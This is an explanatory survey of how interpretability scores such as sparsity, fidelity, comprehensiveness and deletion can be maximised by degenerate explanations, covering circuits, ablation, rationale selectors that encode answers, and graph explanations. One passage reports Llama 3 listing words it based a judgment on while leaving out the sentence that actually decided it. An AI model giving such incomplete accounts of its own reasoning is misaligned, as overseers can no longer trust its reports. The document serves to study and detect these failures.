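# Degenerate solutions to interpretability metrics such as sparsity and fidelity

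## How explanations are scored, and why the scores have trivial maxima

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read off from those numbers why the network rejected a loan application or finished a sentence with "Mary". Researchers therefore look for an explanation, a simplified account of the network's behaviour that is small enough for a person to follow. Some explanations pick out the few words of the input that mattered most to a decision. Others pick out a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) that carries out a particular behaviour. An explanation can also rewrite the network's internal activity using a dictionary of more readable units, called latents, or match parts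 of the network to the steps of a human-written algorithm.

Every network has a huge number of candidate explanations, and researchers mostly choose among them by numerical scores, partly because people are poor judges of which explanation is true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that anyone who understood a model well enough to recognise a true explanation of it would not need one. Programs that search for circuits automatically also need a score to maximise, and leaderboards need one to rank methods by. For example, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a contest whose organisers compared circuit-finding methods by a fidelity score taken across many circuit sizes.

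Explanations are usually scored on sparsity, which rises as the explanation gets smaller, and fidelity, which rises as the output obtained from the explanation alone gets closer to the full model's output. Both are reasonable goals, but an explanation can score well on both without describing the computation the network performs. Such an explanation is degenerate, and the simplest examples are easy to construct.

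### Counting parts and comparing outputs

Sparsity is a matter of counting:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{parts kept}}{\text{parts available}}$$

A circuit with 450 of a network's 1,000 edges has a sparsity of 0.55. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of methods for networks that process graphs, averages the same quantity over all the inputs explained. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) count each node as all of its outgoing edges so that they can compare circuits made of nodes with circuits made of edges. For dictionaries of latents, the usual measure is L0, the number of latents active on an input, where lower means sparser. Anyone with the list of parts can compute these figures without running the network, so the figures don't show whether the right parts were kept.

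Fidelity does require running the network, and it comes in several versions. Take a model that must choose between two answers and gives one of them a probability of 90%, and a circuit that gives the same answer 60%. Agreement is the share of inputs on which circuit and model pick the same answer. On this input they do, so the circuit gets full marks. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole distribution of probabilities, P, with the circuit's, Q:

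$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more; here it is about 0.23. Circuit researchers often use logits instead, the raw scores a network gives each possible answer before converting them into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 2.2 for the model and 0.41 for the circuit. Dividing the circuit's difference by the model's gives the share of the logit difference recovered, about 18%. The same circuit on the same input therefore scores 100% on one measure of fidelity and 18% on another.

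Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used the logit difference to test one of the most studied circuits in the field. They examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop together and John then hands a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has not been repeated. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Their circuit of 26 attention heads (components that move information between word positions) had an average difference 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's. Such an average can make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that on many individual sentences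 the same circuit overshot the full model's logit difference or fell far short of it.

### Switching off the rest of the network

The standard way to get an output from a circuit alone is ablation. Researchers run the whole network but replace each outside part's activation (the number or numbers it outputs) with a stand-in value. The network needs these values because later components still take input from the parts outside the circuit.

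Suppose a network classifies film reviews, and one of its units outputs 11 on favourable reviews and 9 on unfavourable ones. The next step subtracts 10 and labels the review favourable if the result is positive and unfavourable if it is negative. Zero ablation sets the unit to 0. The result is then −10, ten times as far from zero as any result the step normally produces, and the network labels every review unfavourable with high confidence. Mean ablation sets the unit to its average, 10, which keeps the constant part of the signal and removes only what varies between reviews. The result is then 0, which favours neither label. Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with its value on another review, so the next step receives a 9 or an 11, which is a normal value but comes from the wrong review.

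Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a unit's average output as a built-in constant. The choice of ablation can also change which parts of a network appear to matter. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer (the type of network behind language models) whose weights a compiler had written from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are an "x". The network uses one of its edges only for the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge looks dispensable, whereas zero ablation removes it, so the edge looks essential. They concluded that a task has no correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation, and in ordinary language models the choice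 can change a circuit's fidelity substantially. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly includes "under specified interventions" in the definition of a circuit.

### The empty explanation and the whole model

Each score alone can be maximized without looking at the network. Deleting every edge gives a sparsity of 1, and keeping every edge gives perfect fidelity because the "explanation" is then the model itself. Researchers know about the fidelity maximum. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, justifies scoring size on the ground that the complete input fully determines what the model does. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) adds a size penalty to its training objective to rule out the "trivial solution" of selecting the entire model. But the size penalty has its own trivial optimum, the empty circuit,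 so the outcome depends on the balance between the penalty and fidelity.

Papers combine fidelity and sparsity in different ways. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains on a weighted sum of terms for output matching and size. *GStarX* (2022), a method for graph networks, multiplies fidelity by sparsity and also reports a harmonic mean.

A score that averages sparsity and agreement can rank an empty circuit above one that describes what the model does. Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of its inputs and "no" to the other half. A circuit that does describe the model's behavior keeps 45% of the edges and agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, so it scores (0.55 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.725. A circuit with no edges gives the same answer every time, because the input can't affect its output, so it agrees with the model on half of the inputs. It scores (1.00 + 0.50)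 / 2 = 0.75.

The table compares these two with the whole model and with a fragment that has 2% of the edges. The fragment responds to a single frequent cue and agrees with the model on 70% of inputs. All the figures are invented.

| Explanation | Sparsity | Agreement | Average | Product | Harmonic mean | Average, agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
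| Honest circuit | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.495 | 0.68 | 0.675 |
| Fragment | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Empty circuit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the scores still puts the empty circuit slightly ahead of the non-degenerate one, while the harmonic mean puts the non-degenerate circuit slightly ahead. In a weighted average, the non-degenerate circuit beats the empty one if sparsity has less than about 47% of the total weight, and beats the whole model if sparsity has more than about 15%. Researchers can't determine from the network which weight in that range to use, and the range would be different on another task.

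A cruder remedy is to set a minimum fidelity. Requiring a circuit to reach 85% agreement before its size is scored excludes both the empty circuit and the fragment. This works because the task is balanced. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of inputs, a circuit with no edges that always answers "yes" agrees with it 90% of the time, so it passes the minimum with perfect sparsity.

Correcting for chance deals with the unbalanced case. The corrected score is (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the agreement of an explanation with no content. The honest circuit then has a corrected agreement of 0.80 and the empty one has 0, on this task or any other. Mueller and colleagues build the same idea into their logit-based fidelity:

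$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

Here m is the logit difference, and the formula gives 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model. Instead of picking a single circuit size, they measure f at sizes from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them and take the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is the best score. As a baseline, they put randomly chosen circuits through the same procedure. On the sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, the random circuits scored 0.75 and the best method scored 0.02. By their arithmetic, a method that recovered nothing at any size up to half of the network would also score about 0.75, so choosing edges at random gains almost nothing on this measure.

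These corrections are useful and remove the empty circuit, but the fragment in the table still scores higher than the honest circuit after the correction for chance, 0.69 to 0.675. Fixing the size in advance and then maximising fidelity also has a loophole. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compared methods that explain a single prediction as a weighted sum of a few input features. LIME, a popular method of this type, sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own method, which they attributed to LIME not having to reproduce the model's output on the input being explained.

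A case from Wang and colleagues is more worrying because neither circuit in it is trivial. They compared their 26-head circuit with a smaller version that left out two classes of heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it scored better on both sparsity and fidelity. But when they knocked out the same heads in a circuit and in the full model, either at random or a class at a time, the smaller circuit diverged from the model much more than the larger one did. The smaller circuit lacked backup parts that the model could use when other heads were removed.

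### The same output by a different mechanism

Researchers have discussed the gap between matching a model's output and describing how it works since at least Jacovi and Goldberg. They distinguished plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They also found that researchers' tests for faithfulness rested on unstated assumptions. Fidelity tests relied on what they called the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this were true, comparing outputs would be enough to test whether an explanation is faithful.

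An explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them, just as different sorting algorithms put a list into the same order by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this comparison to introduce mechanistic faithfulness, the property of describing the computation that the model really performs. Fidelity is evidence for that property but is easy to mistake for it, especially because circuit researchers commonly call their fidelity scores "faithfulness" and often call a circuit "faithful" just because its output matches the model's.

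Olah also built a case in which the two differ. A small network computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using one unit for positive values and one for negative values. To stand in for this network, he trained a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Ordinarily the transcoder learned the same units as the original. He then made one input, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit devoted to that input that produced the whole output at once, although the original network has no such unit. This improves the score because memorising the input takes one active unit instead of three, which increases sparsity while keeping the output correct.

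Olah presents the note as preliminary, and largely removed the memorising unit by also penalising differences in how the two networks' outputs respond to small changes in their inputs. The example still matters because the pressure towards sparsity produced the false mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy model with a known answer, where the stand-in replaced a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of single steps that behaved the same way.

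Some researchers would reply that explanations are meant to predict a model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This definition seems right for a user who wants predictions about cases close to those already tested, and fidelity on new inputs of the same kind measures how well an explanation supports them. Fidelity is a weaker guide to what the model will do in circumstances unlike the test, because two mechanisms that agree on the tested inputs can differ elsewhere.

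Mechanistic faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that a strict yes-or-no standard is unproductive, since every explanation is an approximation and will fail on some input. An explanation is degenerate only when its score comes from something other than the model's mechanism. A circuit that largely captures the mechanism but fails on one input in ten is merely imperfect.

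### Four routes to a degenerate explanation

The easiest way for an explanation to score well is to include too little, as the empty circuit and the one-cue fragment do. Wang and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a model runs two identical circuits side by side and answers if either fires. One circuit alone reproduces the output perfectly at half the size, so leaving the other out improves sparsity without reducing fidelity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found signs of this in a small trained model. With 20 neurons each, 14 of 16 circuits had a fidelity of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 of the 16. In the other cases much of the probability could survive, which points to redundant pathways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*,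 compared a score for whether the selected words alone support a prediction with a score for whether deleting those words undermines it, and showed that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The form of an explanation can also convey information, separately from what the explanation claims. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn only from the kind of token highlighted, but this helps them tell good answers from bad. The system therefore passes a test of usefulness, even though the highlighted tokens are irrelevant to how the model decided.

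Ablation can also inflate scores, because switching off most of a network can leave one that works differently from the original. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5% because other heads, which do not ordinarily do this, took over. Stand-in values can also distort what later components compute, as well as depriving them of information, as the zero did in the film-review network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this effect spoofing, and reduce it by choosing the constant that least damages performance. An automated search over possible circuits can select ones that score well because of such side effects. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier experiments in which researchers got good performance on vision tasks from networks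 with random weights just by choosing which parts to mask, so the selection created a mechanism that the networks had not learned.

The last way to reach a trivial maximum involves explanations that match a network to an algorithm. Mueller and colleagues give the example of addition. A researcher takes a network working on 17 + 25 and overwrites its internal record of "carry the one" with the record from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the proposed algorithm is right, the network should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted. To make the swap, the researcher needs a mapping that locates "carry the one" among the network's activations, and may train that mapping to maximise the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that contest entrants who used non-linear components in training improved substantially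 on earlier results. A more flexible mapping may score higher because it locates a variable that a simpler one missed, or because it has enough capacity to work out the carry from the digits by itself. The score would be the same in either case.

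## Input masks that encode the answer

Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlighter marked content words when the model was right and punctuation when it was wrong. Very similar behavior occurs in practice when researchers train one network to select the important parts of an input and score it by how well another network predicts the answer from those parts.

The network that does the picking, the selector, reads the whole input and outputs a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which features (pixels, words or medical measurements) to keep. The other network, the predictor, receives the input with the remaining features blanked out and outputs a label. L2X and INVASE, two popular methods of this type, train both networks together. INVASE maximises

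$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\right]$$

where x is the input, y the label, s the mask and m(x,s) the masked input. The first term rewards accurate prediction from the kept features, which serves as the fidelity score here. R(s) counts the kept features, and λ sets how heavily they count against the explanation. L2X fixes the number of features in advance instead. The attraction of both methods is speed, because a trained selector explains a new input in one pass, whereas LIME has to run the model many times for each input.

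Researchers who work on text use the same design and call the kept words a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who introduced the *ERASER* benchmark for rationales, describe these explanations as faithful "by construction" because the predictor receives only the selected words.

The predictor receives the positions of the selected features as well as their values. Suppose each image belongs to class A or B, and the selector keeps the top-left pixel of every A and the top-right pixel of every B. Both pixels are white in every image, so their values carry no information about the class. The predictor can still learn that a visible top-left pixel means A and a visible top-right pixel means B, and it will be right whenever the selector is. If the images have 784 pixels, the explanation has a sparsity of 0.999 and loses no accuracy. But the selector does all of the classification,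 and how it does so remains unexplained.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that the training objective favours this solution. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector that keeps at most one feature per input scores best. The sparsity penalty favours such a code because showing the strokes of a handwritten digit takes dozens of pixels, while signalling which digit it is takes one. They extended the proof to uncertain labels, where different masks can stand for different probabilities.

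### An early sighting in beer reviews

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) had already described this problem in work on text. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, they called it degeneration and gave the example of a selector that highlights a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. They looked for it in a model that predicted from beer reviews whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. When they required very short rationales from this existing model, it tended to select colour words such as "yellow". They took this as a sign that the selector was using some colour words to signal a good review and others to signal a bad one. This evidence is only suggestive, since a beer's colour is part of its appearance.

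Their better evidence came from the words the selector left out. They built a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words to match it. Using about eight words per review, the predictor was 87.0% accurate, almost the same as a classifier with the whole text (87.1%). But a separate classifier trained only on the unselected words was 85.8% accurate, compared with 83.1% when they removed random words instead. Removing the rationale therefore reduced accuracy less than removing random words, even though the rationale alone was enough to nearly match the full-text accuracy.

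To address this, Yu and colleagues trained the classifier for unselected words alongside the other two networks and penalised the selector when that classifier did well. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 73.6% and lowered the main predictor's by 1.7 points. Guessing would give about 50% on this task, so the unselected words still contained a good deal of information about the label. On a related task with human annotations, the penalty raised the share of selected words that people had also marked from 68% to 86%. Accuracy fell by about one point, so choosing between the two models by accuracy would have favoured the one with the worse explanations.

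The problem still occurs in recent work. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that the rationale network it used degenerated in most cases, usually into a positional code. To address this, it discarded versions of the network whose selected positions differed too much between classes. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reviews fixes that give additional modules access to the full text, and cites work from 2022 which found that some of these fixes cannot guarantee to prevent degeneration.

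### Testing selections with random masks

To break the connection between the mask and the label, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator network, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs in which each feature had a 50% chance of staying visible. The positions of the visible features then carry no information about the label, so with enough training EVAL-X estimates the probability of each label given only the values of those features. Researchers can then feed it the selections they want to test.

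They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. A network given the whole image was 97.8% accurate. BASE-X in the table is a control that they trained jointly, like L2X and INVASE.

| Method | Accuracy of the method's own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

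L2X was using a single pixel per image. Its selections were worth almost nothing to EVAL-X, since guessing among ten digits gives about 10%.

REAL-X comes from the same paper as EVAL-X. Its predictor also learns from random masks, and its selector has to find features that are informative to that predictor. REAL-X therefore optimises nearly the same quantity that EVAL-X measures, which partly explains its lead in the right-hand column. A trial on chest X-rays gives more independent support. Two radiologists looked at the regions each method selected in 50 images and ranked the four methods by whether the regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. But the trial tests plausibility, so it can't establish what the predictor relied on.

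Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes heart scans informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to pass to the predictor, and leave troponin itself out of the explanation. In three artificial datasets with such a switch, the jointly trained methods selected the switch between 24% and 62% of the time, whereas REAL-X always did. Even so, the predictor of INVASE, one of the jointly trained methods, was about as accurate as REAL-X's.

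Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that EVAL-X can fail to detect explanations that encode the answer. They took a classifier of film reviews that was 92.5% accurate and built explanations using only its predicted label. For a review classified as positive, they listed the words in it that were most typical of positive reviews in the training data. With one word, EVAL-X's accuracy was only 61.5%, low enough for the encoding to be detected. With ten words its accuracy was 83.7%, within the 10% margin that they allowed before counting an explanation as detected, and with a hundred it was 92.4%. Someone with access to EVAL-X's weights needs only one word, because they can search each review for a word that produces the desired answer.

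### A definition of encoding

These disputes were hard to settle while "encoding the answer" had no general definition. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supplied one. Let v be a set of features and a their values, and let E be 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that really occur,

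$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

The right-hand side conditions on the values alone, and the left-hand side also conditions on the selector having chosen them. In the corner-pixel example, if the classes are equally common, a white top-left pixel leaves the probability of class A at one half, but learning that the selector chose that pixel raises the probability to 1. An explanation that always shows the same features can't encode the answer, because its choice never varies.

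The definition also covers inputs that, like troponin, determine which other input matters. Puli and colleagues use an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label copies a with probability 0.9, and otherwise it copies b with probability 0.9. An explanation could show only a when c is heads and only b when c is tails. Somebody who knows only the value of a can predict the label with 70% accuracy, because the label depends on a only half the time. Somebody who also knows that the selector chose a can infer that c was heads and reach 90%.

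EVAL-X can score this explanation higher than one that doesn't encode the answer. The table gives the scores for the coins, calculated with Puli and colleagues' formulas. The scores are average log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
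| c, together with a or b | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X gives its best score to the full explanation in the last row, and Puli and colleagues proved that explanations with the optimal score never encode. This is consistent with the findings of Hsia and colleagues, because the proof concerns log-probabilities under the exact data distribution, while they measured the accuracy of a trained approximation and only had to come close to the top score. The guarantee also fails when an explanation may contain only one feature, because the full explanation is then ruled out and the encoding one scores best. Such limits are common because users usually want short explanations.

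STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' score, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X. The penalty is the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the values shown. It measures how much information about the label the choice adds to those values, and it is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. In their experiments, multiplying the penalty by 20 was enough to make every known encoding explanation score below every known non-encoding one.

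This test detected encoding in REAL-X itself. Each test image had four patches, and the colour on the left determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal for every image and never revealed the colour. Random masks had removed the single-pixel code but did not prevent this subtler form of encoding.

They also asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge short film reviews and list every word it had based its judgment on. Each review contained one adjective about the writer's day and one about the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, and an explanation that doesn't encode the answer can't score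 below −0.69 on this task.

An explanation that omits the switch may be just incomplete rather than degenerate, because the coin it shows really did produce the label, unlike the white pixel in the corner. STRIPE-X treats the coin and the pixel alike. It also ranks an explanation that always shows c, which predicts nothing by itself, above one that shows the decisive coin, though many users would prefer the coin. STRIPE-X therefore seems more useful for detecting encoded answers than for ranking explanations. It also relies on trained estimates of the probabilities, which can be wrong. An explanation that passes STRIPE-X may still not be mechanistically faithful, because a set of informative inputs doesn't describe how the model combines them.

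### Erasing the marked features

Many explanation methods have no selector to train. They mark the important features for an existing model, and researchers check the marks by erasing part of the input. DeYoung and colleagues made two such scores standard for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the marked words are deleted, and sufficiency compares its confidence on the marked words alone with its confidence on the full text:

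$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{text without marked words})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{marked words only}) - p(\text{full text})$$

Here p is the probability of the label the model originally predicted. If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident after the deletion, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The formula for sufficiency follows Hsia and colleagues, who reversed the sign so that higher is better. DeYoung and colleagues explicitly did not claim that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were the best measures. Both remain in use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that give each feature a score, lists them as measures of faithfulness.

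Training on complete reviews doesn't constrain a model's outputs on reviews with a tenth of their words missing, or with only that tenth left. The model's confidence may fall because the deleted words mattered or because the remaining text is unlike the training data, and the score doesn't distinguish these two causes.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") as a solution. Researchers delete the marked features throughout the training data and train a new model on what is left, so that the model they test has been trained on incomplete inputs. But Hsia and colleagues point out that the new model isn't the one that needed explaining, and Jethani and colleagues note that retraining lets it learn whatever code the masks contain. The explanation that shows a or b depending on c also gets the top score under ROAR, because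 the remaining coins carry no information about the label once the relevant one is removed.

Hsia and colleagues showed how much a model's behaviour on fragments can affect the scores. They trained a detector to distinguish complete reviews, marked words alone, and reviews with the marked words removed, and to identify the original predicted label in the last two cases. They then wrapped the detector around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper passed complete reviews to the classifier, but reported 100% confidence in the original label for marked words alone and 0% for reviews without them.

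The table gives the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which can't exceed 1, on film reviews. Each method marked 10% of the words. Attention uses weights from inside the model, integrated gradients uses derivatives of the model's output, and the method in the last row marks words at random.

| Source of the marked words | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |
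| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Random | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness, which rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4 in these results, but it fell by up to 1.5 points on two of the five datasets because the detector sometimes misclassified a complete text as a fragment. Random words with the wrapper scored more than twice as high as the best real method without it.

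On fragments of reviews, the wrapped classifier does behave as a different model, and its confidence depends on the marked words in the way the scores indicate. But people want explanations of what it does with complete reviews, and wrapping it changed neither its predictions nor its explanations there. The experiment required deliberate manipulation, so it isn't evidence that published scores are inflated. It does show that a research group could raise its leaderboard rank without improving its explanations.

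### Deletion scores in pruned vision models

Researchers use similar scores for images. An attribution map ranks pixels by importance, and the deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as pixels are removed in that order, most important first. Lower is better because removing the important pixels should reduce confidence quickly. The insertion score is calculated the same way, but pixels are added to a blank image, and higher is better.

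The insertion and deletion scores both depend on what replaces a missing pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which optimised the insertion score directly and then examined the network's hidden computation, reports that black inputs with no content can produce high confidence. Researchers still optimise these scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for maximising the area between the insertion and deletion curves, but evaluates the results with two kinds of replacement because of this sensitivity.

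A deletion score can improve for the wrong reason even when nobody manipulates it. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) studied pruning, which removes most of a trained network's weights. People often expect pruning to make networks easier to interpret. After Zhang removed 90% of a vision model's weights and retrained it somewhat, its deletion score fell from 0.216 to 0.084. Lower scores are supposed to indicate better attribution maps, so at face value the maps had become much better.

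Zhang also deleted pixels in random order. The score for random deletion fell even further, from 0.394 to 0.093. The maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 to 0.01, so they had become almost useless for identifying which pixels mattered. The pruned model lost confidence whichever pixels were deleted. It also kept only 2% of its accuracy when Zhang replaced a random 10% of its internal activations with their averages, compared with 76% for the original model. The maps kept their full advantage of 0.18 on a control model that was retrained but not pruned, so the pruning caused their advantage to shrink.

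Part of the fall in the deletion score came from lower confidence on intact images, which dropped from 0.78 to 0.59. Even after dividing by that confidence, the score appears to improve, from 0.265 to 0.131, so this common correction would not have revealed the problem. The insertion score would have been a warning sign, since it worsened from 0.599 to 0.354.

Subtracting a random baseline also lowers most of the inflated scores in Hsia and colleagues' results. LIME's lead over random words is 0.42 with the original classifier and 0.05 with the wrapper. However, they trained a separate detector for each method, including the random one. If a detector were trained only to recognise LIME's selections, the scores for random words might stay low, and LIME's score would still be inflated after the subtraction. A random baseline reveals a model that reacts badly to any missing input, but it may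 not reveal one that reacts to a particular method's masks.

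## Graph explanations scored by fidelity and sparsity

Fidelity and sparsity are the standard pair of scores for explanations of graph neural networks, which make predictions about graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it in every layer using messages from the node's neighbours. After a few layers, the network pools the numbers from all the nodes and classifies the graph, for instance by whether the molecule causes mutations. The explanation is usually a subgraph, the few nodes and edges that supposedly decided the prediction.

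For most real graphs, nobody knows which subgraph is the correct explanation, so researchers score candidates by deleting parts of the graph and measuring how the model's output changes. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) reports that most such evaluations use fidelity measures and sparsity, and often don't account for how the altered graphs may be unlike anything in the training data.

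### Scoring one molecule

Graph researchers split fidelity into two scores. For a graph G and an explanation S,

$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = p(G) - p(G \text{ without } S)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}^- = p(G) - p(S \text{ alone})$$

where p is the probability of the label that the network originally predicted. A high Fidelity+ suggests that the prediction needed the subgraph, and a low Fidelity− suggests that the subgraph was enough by itself. They correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text, with sufficiency in its original form, where lower is better.

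Suppose a network gives nitrotoluene a 0.90 probability of causing mutations. This molecule is a ring of six carbon atoms with a methyl group and a nitro group attached, and it has ten bonds if hydrogen is ignored. In MUTAG, a standard dataset of molecules, researchers usually treat the nitro group's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds as the correct explanation. The table compares them with two ring bonds, which we assume do not affect how the network classifies intact molecules. All the probabilities are invented.

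| Explanation | Sparsity | p without it | Fidelity+ | p of it alone | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Two ring bonds | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Whole molecule | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The whole molecule is a trivial explanation, but it scores worse than the nitro group only on sparsity. It scores better on both fidelity metrics, a problem that *Zorro* (2021) points out for Fidelity+. It also scores better on the "characterization score" described in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and (1 − Fidelity−). That score is 0.82 for the whole molecule and 0.72 for the nitro group.

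*FlowX* (2022) compares explanation methods at similar levels of sparsity. But as *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* notes, the same sparsity can affect different graphs differently. If the decisive pattern has six edges, an explanation with a sparsity of 0.9 can include all six in a graph of 60 edges, but only two in a graph of 20.

### Broken molecules and default classes

In the table, the two ring bonds have nearly the same Fidelity+ as the nitro group, although the network doesn't use them. Deleting them breaks the ring, and as with deleted words, the network's confidence could fall just because the result is unlike its training data. Fidelity− has the same weakness. A two-bond fragment is far smaller than any molecule in MUTAG, so the network may misclassify it even if those two bonds did decide the original prediction. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of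 Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2023) traces the unreliability of both scores to this shift away from the training data.

A fragment of a graph can also preserve the prediction without containing any evidence for it. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a network that had to distinguish graphs containing a "house" (a small pattern of nodes) from graphs containing a cycle. It learned to recognize only houses and classified everything else as a cycle. For such a network, any single edge of a cycle graph has a perfect Fidelity− of 0, because one edge doesn't contain a house. If the graph has 25 edges, that edge has a sparsity of 0.96. The whole cycle has a Fidelity+ of 0, because deleting it doesn't create a house either.

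*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists this among the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified in 2021. An explanation method can't find the cycle, because the network doesn't use it. The accurate explanation is that the graph contains no house, and a subgraph can't express that. The network isn't malfunctioning, since in the theoretical analysis by Zheng and colleagues, the best possible classifier also predicts the most common class when it finds no informative pattern.

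### Deleting a tenth of the edges

Zheng and colleagues proposed deleting a random subset of edges instead of all of them. Their robust Fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with probability 0.1, and their robust Fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and removes each edge outside it with probability 0.1. Both average over many random draws. The altered graphs stay close to real ones, and the network needs no retraining.

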